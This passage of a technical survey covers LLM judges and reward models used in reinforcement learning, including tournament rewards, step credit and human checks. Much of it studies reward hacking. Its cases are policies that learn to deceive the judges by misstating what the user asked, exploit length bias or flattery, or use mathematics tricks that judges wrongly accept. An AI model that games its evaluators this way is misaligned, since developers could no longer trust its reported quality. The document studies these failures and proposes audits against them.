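Qwen2.5-72B supplied the training rewards and also graded the benchmark. To check for overfitting to this judge, Yang and colleagues had a newer Qwen3 model regrade models from the first pass. All four tournament settings in this check beat every alternative, scoring 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5 for all pairs. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where the best tournament setting scored 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best pointwise method 50.6.

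### Giving credit to single steps

ArenaRL gives every step of a run the same advantage. If an agent plans an excellent trip in ten steps, one of them a pointless search, training reinforces the search as strongly as the step that found the right train. *ArenaFlow* keeps ArenaRL's seeded bracket but assigns some of the credit to individual steps.

After each match, the judge also names the steps that helped the winner most. The advantage of a step is:

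A_step = A_run + max(A_run, 0) × g

A_run is the run's advantage from its final place in the tournament, and g is the step's share of credit, from 0 to 1. The program calculates g by adding up the weights of the rounds in which the judge named the step, then dividing by the highest total for any step in the run. Later rounds count more because the opponents are stronger. The weight of round m out of D is proportional to exp(ηm/D), where η controls how quickly the weights grow.

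A bracket of 16 runs has four rounds, and with η = 1 their weights are about 0.17, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35. The winning run has an advantage of 1.63. If the judge named the train search in all four rounds, that step has g = 1 and an advantage of 3.25. A step named only in the first round gets about 1.90, and a step that was never named stays at 1.63. The method leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it never assigns extra blame to a bad step.

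The judge also describes reusable strategies, which the paper calls skills. A language model merges the skills from the champion's matches into a short set of instructions, such as to check whether a ticket includes the cable car. The program adds the three most suitable skills to the prompt for later runs and retires skills that the judge rarely credits with a win.

| Method | Travel | Research |
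|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL | 35.9 | 54.7 |
| ArenaFlow | 55.4 | 69.1 |
| ArenaFlow without credit for steps | 48.6 | – |
| ArenaFlow without skills | 41.2 | – |

ArenaRL scored lower in this experiment than in its own paper, probably because neither method started with imitation learning here. Against ArenaRL's original results, ArenaFlow's lead shrinks from 19.5 to 13.6 points on travel and from 14.4 to 4.8 on research.

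Removing the credit for steps lowered the score on the travel benchmark by 6.8 points, and removing the written skills lowered it by 14.2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the skills. The agent's prompt for this benchmark has a slot for them, so some of the gain may come from better instructions at test time rather than a better policy.

The credit for steps still looks useful, and the judge assigns it fairly well. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang and colleagues had three people label the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. They agreed with 82% of the steps the judge named, and the judge found 77% of the steps they marked. Assigning this credit requires few extra judge calls because it uses comparisons the judge makes anyway. Training with ArenaFlow took 248 judge calls, compared with 240 for ArenaRL, and used about 30% more tokens.

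### What if all the answers are equally good?

Suppose the policy writes eight thank-you notes that differ only in a word or two. Ideally, training on them would not change the policy. But ArenaRL's formula gives the top-ranked note an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom-ranked note −1.53, the same advantages it would give if the top note were moving and the bottom one insulting.

Other rewards can also turn errors into advantages, though less often than a strict ranking does. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers groups of eight correct answers and a grader that marks each answer right or wrong. If the grader makes independent mistakes 5% of the time, 34% of these groups contain an error and produce a false training signal. When only one of the eight is marked wrong, its advantage is −2.47. A strict ranking produces a false signal for every group of equal answers, because it allows no ties.

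The Bradley-Terry model shows how much noise this adds. Suppose the judge compares all pairs, and each of the eight answers beats the next best only 51% of the time. The best answer then beats the worst 57% of the time, and quality accounts for about 2% of the variance in the answers' win rates. If each answer instead beats the next best 62% of the time, the best beats the worst 97% of the time, and quality accounts for about 70% of the variance. The ranks produce advantages of the same size in both cases.

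With pointwise scores, a developer can shrink the updates from groups of similar answers by not dividing by the standard deviation. That doesn't work with ranks, because their standard deviation is the same in every group. Repeating the tournament doesn't help either if the program rescales the totals, as in *Tournament-GRPO*. After many repeats, eight equal answers would have nearly equal totals, but rescaling would stretch the small differences to the full range from 0 to 1.

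#### Are rankings mostly noise in practice?

Rollouts are rarely identical, and real rankings contain much more than noise. *Prioritizing the Best* reported a variance of 0.016 for repeated rankings, far below the roughly 0.107 that random ranks of eight answers would have on ArenaRL's scale, though the two scales may not match exactly.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ranks more directly in *GOPO*. They trained Qwen3 models on summarization and chat using a reward model that outputs only a number, and converted each group's scores to evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. At most stages of training, the models trained on ranks won more comparisons than those trained with GRPO, and they reached GRPO's final reward sooner. Both methods used the same scores, so discarding the size of the differences helped in this case.

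However, for groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are about 31% larger than GRPO's (in root mean square). Choi and colleagues show that this makes the updates larger and more variable, particularly in small groups, so some of the faster progress may come from larger steps. They see amplifying small differences as a benefit, as long as the differences are reliable.

#### Letting answers tie

A developer can reduce the noise by allowing ties. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a win. For mathematics and programming problems, it matches each new solution against the best, middle and worst of those already finished, then uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into scores. If every match is a tie, all the scores are equal. But the program also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a single wrong verdict among otherwise equal solutions could still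 give one of them the maximum reward.

One method runs the tournament only when a rule-based checker gives every solution in the group the same reward, such as when all are wrong. This improved results by an average of 7.6% over the checker alone. Open-ended tasks have no such checker, but a developer could similarly test first whether the judge can reliably tell a group's answers apart. If most verdicts reverse when the order of the answers is switched, skipping the group would probably lose little.

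### Rankings can't show progress

The average reward in ArenaRL is always 0.5, whether the travel plans are useless or excellent. A developer watching this average during training would see a flat line whether the policy improved or got worse. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that their tournament rewards can't be used to tell when training has converged. They use these rewards only to check that the reward calculation is working, and they measure progress on a separate benchmark.

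Tournament rewards have an advantage early in training. A weak policy loses every comparison against a strong reference and learns nothing, but a tournament among its own answers always has a winner. Zhang and colleagues tested ArenaRL on a Qwen3 model that hadn't first imitated any examples. Its score on searches for nearby places rose from 0 to 71% in 160 training steps.

The disadvantage is that training reinforces the winner even if it is bad. If all eight research reports invent their sources, the one that does it most convincingly may come first and get an advantage of 1.53. The developer needs a separate minimum standard, such as a check that every cited page exists, and has to apply it before the ranking or make it count for more than a win.

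*Tournament Style RL* instead collects a small, fixed set of reference answers of varying quality and ranks them before training. During training, it scores new answers by comparing them with this set. If the policy improves, its answers can beat more of the references, so the average reward can rise. Like any fixed reference, the set will eventually become too easy.

A developer can also keep the group tournament for training and use fixed answers only to measure progress. Every hundred steps, for instance, the judge could compare a few new rollouts with answers saved from the start of the run. This adds few judgments and doesn't affect the reward, but the result still depends on one judge, so a different judge or a person should do some of the comparisons.

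## Do these reward models produce better answers, or answers that fool the judge?

Both can happen, sometimes within one training run. People have preferred answers from models trained with these judges, and a trial on a shopping site raised customer satisfaction. But reinforcement learning makes anything that earns a high reward more common, including answers that only look good to the judge. Scores from a second language model don't always reveal this reward hacking, because the same answers may fool both models.

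### Gains that people noticed

Jia and colleagues used their pairwise judge to train two writing models. Writing-Zero started from a base model, and Writing-R1 from one that had already learned to reason and follow instructions by imitating examples. People then compared Writing-R1 with two other models on 166 test cases:

| Opponent | Writing-R1 better | No difference | Writing-R1 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
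| Its own starting model | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The same starting model trained with a number-only reward model | 28 | 120 | 18 |

A split of 47 to 13 is far too uneven to be chance, but two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 almost one time in five. The comparison is therefore good evidence that training with the pairwise judge improved the writing, but only weak evidence that this judge works better than the number-only judge.

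Writing-Zero wasn't part of this comparison, but it mostly avoided a common problem with writing models trained with reward models, which often follow a text with a long explanation of how well it meets the request. Writing-Zero's explanations had an average length of 58, or about 4% of the response. When Jia and colleagues trained the same base model with their number-only reward model instead, the explanations averaged 417, or about 22%. Those from a model that had only imitated examples averaged 125.

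The model trained with number-only rewards also sometimes wrote gibberish. It still scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, above Writing-Zero's 8.29 and every other model in the comparison. On Jia and colleagues' own test, which uses a reward model trained on human preferences for the test requests, it scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84. The two automated tests ranked these two models in opposite orders, and someone had to look at the answers to tell which test to trust.

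### A trial with shoppers

*E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further and measured the effect on customers. It trains a judge for the shopping agent on Taobao, an Alibaba marketplace, using labels based on what shoppers did rather than annotators' opinions. Suppose a shopper compared three kettles and bought the second. A language model turns this history into a conversation, then writes an answer that fits the purchase and a version of it with one fault, such as a wrong product fact or a forgotten preference. The judge has to pick the answer without the fault. For final recommendations, it has to choose between the product the shopper bought and a similar one they considered.

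E-GenRM writes criteria for the request, gives each a weight, and scores both answers on every criterion. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for the right choice and a smaller one for getting its facts right:

R = R_outcome + 0.25 × R_facts

Another model checks the factual claims in each assessment against the available evidence and scores the assessment 1 if it is supported, 0.5 if partly supported and 0 if unsupported. R_facts is the average of these scores. A judge that makes the right choice (R_outcome = 1) but whose assessments are all partly supported earns 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.125. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter judge, removing the fact check lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.2%, while removing the reward for the right choice lowered it to 54.2%.

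In a 14-day trial on Taobao, an agent trained with E-GenRM raised the share of satisfied users by 2.33 percentage points and the share of conversations with effective help by 1.39 points. The first gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), and the second is somewhat less certain (p = 0.043). This evidence is valuable because it comes from real customers, but Sun and colleagues don't describe the agent they used for comparison. The new agent also showed product cards more often and cut delays among its slowest responses by 18%, and either change could have pleased shoppers.

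An offline test gives a better idea of how much the choice of judge mattered. It used the same starting agent, tasks and amount of training with two different judges, and a separate evaluation model scored the results:

| Training with GRPO | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, adjusted to match experts | 0.715 |
| E-GenRM | 0.728 |

More than four fifths of the improvement also appeared with the general-purpose judge, so it may be due more to training with a competent judge than to E-GenRM in particular.

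### Training against one judge and checking with another

A developer can find out when a rising reward stops meaning better answers by having a stronger judge check the policy's work. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct. They then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of those scores.

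Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning. Others first imitated the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

A prediction of 6 for an answer that deserves 8 earns about 0.95, and a prediction of 0 for an answer that deserves 9 earns 0.

The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. At regular intervals, the small judge and the gold-standard judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold-standard judge's fall, the policy has learned to exploit the small judge.

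This happened with every judge that didn't reason. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose for a while and then dropped. A larger judge delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting policy didn't prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold-standard scores kept rising along with the small judge's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It consistently wrote text that misled the judge about what the request allowed and how good the answer was. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation, and several attempts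 to strengthen them failed.

The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and well above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). But it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies didn't reach similar results.

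#### Why did only some judges lead to this?

The small judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge doesn't explain the difference. On the scale below, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
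| 8B, reasoning learned only through reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning first learned by imitation | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning first learned by imitation | 89.3 | Very high |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated poorly, while training with the judge that had the lowest agreement in the table produced policies that it rated very highly. The last two judges both imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning. They probably picked up its weaknesses as well, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold-standard judge. The other judges had weaknesses that the gold-standard judge didn't share, so it could expose them.

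Judges that imitated longer reasoning, about 980 tokens rather than 43, also led to much higher gold-standard scores. Liu and colleagues consider these judges more effective because their stated goal was to score highly with the gold-standard judge. For someone who wants a useful answer, the policies that failed visibly are arguably the better outcome, since a developer would notice the falling score and stop training.

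GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that another company's model doesn't have. A judge from a different company could be a better check, though the correlated errors in Kohli's panel of nine judges suggest it wouldn't catch everything.

#### The pairwise version

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compare two answers. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, one without reasoning and one with it, which chose the same answer as the gold-standard judge 90.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively. A Llama-3.1-8B policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward for each answer was the share of the others that it beat, so an answer that beat five of seven others earned 5/7.

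The results followed the same pattern. The policy trained without a reasoning judge got lower scores from the gold-standard judge as training went on, while the one trained with a reasoning judge got high scores by deceiving the gold-standard judge. This time the deception was even more effective on Arena-Hard v2, where the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 often accepted the policy's false account of the user's request, which made the other answer look incomplete.

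So comparing answers doesn't by itself protect against reward hacking, and it took about six times as long as scoring them separately. The experiment didn't test M1's method, which compares each answer with an outside reference. A good reference gives the judge an honest answer to compare with, but the benchmark already did that by taking every opposing answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini.

These results also affect how much to trust other gains measured on Arena-Hard. Hu and colleagues used the same creative-writing test to measure how much training with CE-RM improved Qwen3-8B. Their policy trained for only 250 steps and may well write better stories, but a person would have to read the stories to confirm that, since a language model's score isn't enough.

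### The length bias in M1's judge

Most reward hacking is less extreme. MiniMax found that its judge preferred longer answers to shorter, possibly better ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. M1 writes long reasoning before it answers, so a policy that exploited this preference could produce a lot of useless text.

MiniMax first tried to fix the judge before training the policy. It added training examples that varied more in length, source and quality, along with examples designed to expose the judge's weaknesses, and changed the judge's architecture. These measures often looked sufficient beforehand but failed during reinforcement learning.

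A likely reason is that the policy stops writing the kind of answers the judge was good at scoring. Suppose a developer tests a judge on speeches of 300 to 800 words and finds no preference for length. If slightly longer speeches win slightly more often during training, the policy may be writing 1,500 words a few hundred steps later, and the original test didn't measure how the judge scores speeches that long.

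MiniMax therefore recalibrated the judge during training whenever answers grew longer without better results or deeper reasoning. It also clipped and normalized rewards to limit the influence of extreme values. The report gives no figures for how often MiniMax recalibrated the judge or how well this worked.

For open-ended tasks, it is hard to tell whether the longer answers are better. A program can count words, but if the same judge also measures quality, its length bias will make the extra words look justified. Checking for improvement requires information from outside the judge, such as a few human comparisons between recent answers and shorter versions of them.

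### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Recalibration responds to damage that has already begun. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict reward hacking before training. They used mathematics problems with known answers so they could tell exactly when a judge was wrong. They studied 14 kinds of response that some judges accept as correct even though they contain no real solution.

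A policy can only learn such a trick if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded tricks per step is:

256 × how often the policy produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a policy uses one trick in 4% of its responses, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. It uses another in 1% of its responses, and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time. The first earns about 6.2 rewards per step and the second about 2.3. The policy will probably exploit the first trick sooner, although testing the judge alone would suggest the second.

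Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 policy in 36 runs with seven different judges. In 12 of the runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12, and the trick the policy used most often at the start came first in only 2. In these runs, the policy never learned to exploit a trick with an exposure below 1.92.

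They also recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In four, they blocked one trick with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and correctly predicted the next trick in three of the four. In the other six, they chose two tricks for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct every time.

#### Hard prompts and strong references

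The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are accepted. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only one of eight responses that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of 2.65. On an easy problem, the judge might accept six of the eight, including the trick, whose advantage would then be only 0.58.

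The same situation would arise with M1's rewards if honest rollouts almost never beat the reference, so choosing the strongest available reference could make reward hacking more likely. This is still a prediction, because Lyu and colleagues didn't test comparisons with a reference answer that isn't ground truth.

#### Limits of the prediction

The tricks appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, so Lyu and colleagues added them to a short round of imitation training to make them common enough to study. In three control runs without the added tricks, the policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

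An early audit can also miss tricks that develop later in training. In several runs, a second trick replaced the first, and the judge usually accepted the second more often. The deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment took hundreds of steps to develop, so an audit of the starting policy would probably have missed them. A developer would need to repeat the audit on recent rollouts.

For open-ended tasks, nobody can calculate how often a judge wrongly accepts answers overall. But a developer can write indisputably bad answers, such as a wedding toast that never mentions the couple, and measure how often the judge prefers them to the reference answer. If the policy has begun to produce answers with one of these flaws, that flaw needs attention first.

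### How to test a judge

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its choices with human labels, having it pick the best of several answers, or using it to train a policy and examining the result.

#### Human labels

The easiest test is to compare the judge's choices with human ones, but the result can depend on the scoring rules. On E-GenRM's 373-case benchmark, a judge gets credit only if it picks the experts' choice in both orders. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while a model that outputs only a score for each answer would get 50% by guessing, because its scores don't depend on the order. The 27-billion-parameter E-GenRM scored 82.6%, or 87.4% when it could look up product information. A Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base model on the same preferences scored 66.2%.

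The experts who labelled these cases also saw what the shopper did afterwards, so their labels reflect actual choices as well as opinions. Few tests of essays or poems could include this kind of evidence.

#### Best of N

In the second test, which MiniMax used for questions with ground truth, the judge picks one of N answers. This is closer to reinforcement learning, because the judge has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, often from the same model. Hu and colleagues point to two benchmarks of this kind, RewardBench 2 and PPE Correctness. Other researchers have linked results on these benchmarks to success in training.

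PPE Correctness relies on questions with known answers. For tasks without them, people have to decide whether the judge's pick is better than an average answer. Best-of-N selection is also a much weaker test of a judge than training is. If a deceptive answer turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 attempts contains one only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such answers common.

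#### Training a policy

Training a policy against a judge is the most direct way to see what the judge rewards, but it takes a lot of time and compute. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, and a run with a reasoning judge used 64 GPUs, half of them just for the judge. The result also depends on who scores the finished policy. If only the gold-standard judge had scored them, the deceptive policies would have looked very successful.

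#### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Several experiments have found that a more accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a better model. Jia and colleagues' number-only model was more accurate than their pairwise judge but produced a model that wrote worse, though the training algorithms also differed. Lyu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using two related judges and the same starting policies. The judge with 97.9% accuracy led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy did so in only one.

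Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a policy can exploit only some of them. Two judges could both be right on 80% of test pairs. The first makes its mistakes at random, which slows training but doesn't misdirect it. The second is wrong only when the worse answer opens with flattery, which happens in a fifth of the test pairs. A policy trained with the second judge can learn to flatter in every answer, and the judge's accuracy on those answers may be far below 80%.

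Test pairs also come from a fixed set of answers, while a policy keeps producing new ones during training. A benchmark with 1,000 pairs may contain a single example of a rare flaw, which changes the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If one in 1,000 training answers has that flaw, a run with 256 answers per step produces about 77 examples in 300 steps, and more if the judge rewards the flaw.

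Benchmarks can still show whether a judge is improving. When Hu and colleagues averaged four of CE-RM's evaluations, its average score over five benchmarks rose from 77.4 to 80.2. In groups of four rollouts, the policy trained with these averaged scores reached 48.0 on creative writing, compared with 42.9 for the policy trained with single evaluations. But even in this study, benchmark scores were only loosely related to policy gains. CompassJudger1-32B averaged only 56.5 on the same benchmarks, yet training with it in groups of eight raised the policy's creative-writing score from 14.4 to 39.4.

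A developer can use human labels to reject weak judges, best-of-N selection to compare the remaining ones, and short training runs to choose among the finalists. At each stage of training, people should read a random sample of answers and the ones with the highest rewards. Readers would have noticed the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment after a few examples. A gradual drift toward longer or more flattering answers is harder to see, so they should also compare new answers with earlier ones without knowing which is which.

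### When even experts find it hard

Human checks are less reliable when few people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Research proposals are an example, because nobody knows in advance how a project will turn out and persuasive writing can hide a serious weakness.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues compared the preferences of the two pairs, which had held separate discussions.

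Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. It rose to 68% for revised scores that the researchers were highly confident in. Keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it further, to 77%. Some early disagreements were about which techniques would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

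The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs. On 92 pairs, random guessing will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, and nearly all the other models fell within that range, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents. None of the models came close to matching the researchers, even on pairs chosen because the researchers were confident.

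Models do better when one proposal contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. A judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sound version both times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. A human check suggested that about 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of the failures may come from invalid pairs.

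A policy could exploit the errors that remained. Models tended to favour flawed proposals that looked more specific, transparent or conventional than the sound ones. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to add precise-looking details to a bad experiment. A reader would notice that a wedding toast never mentions the couple, but an expert might need hours to find the flaw in that experiment. When judging a proposal's promise or importance, two experts might not even agree that it has a flaw.
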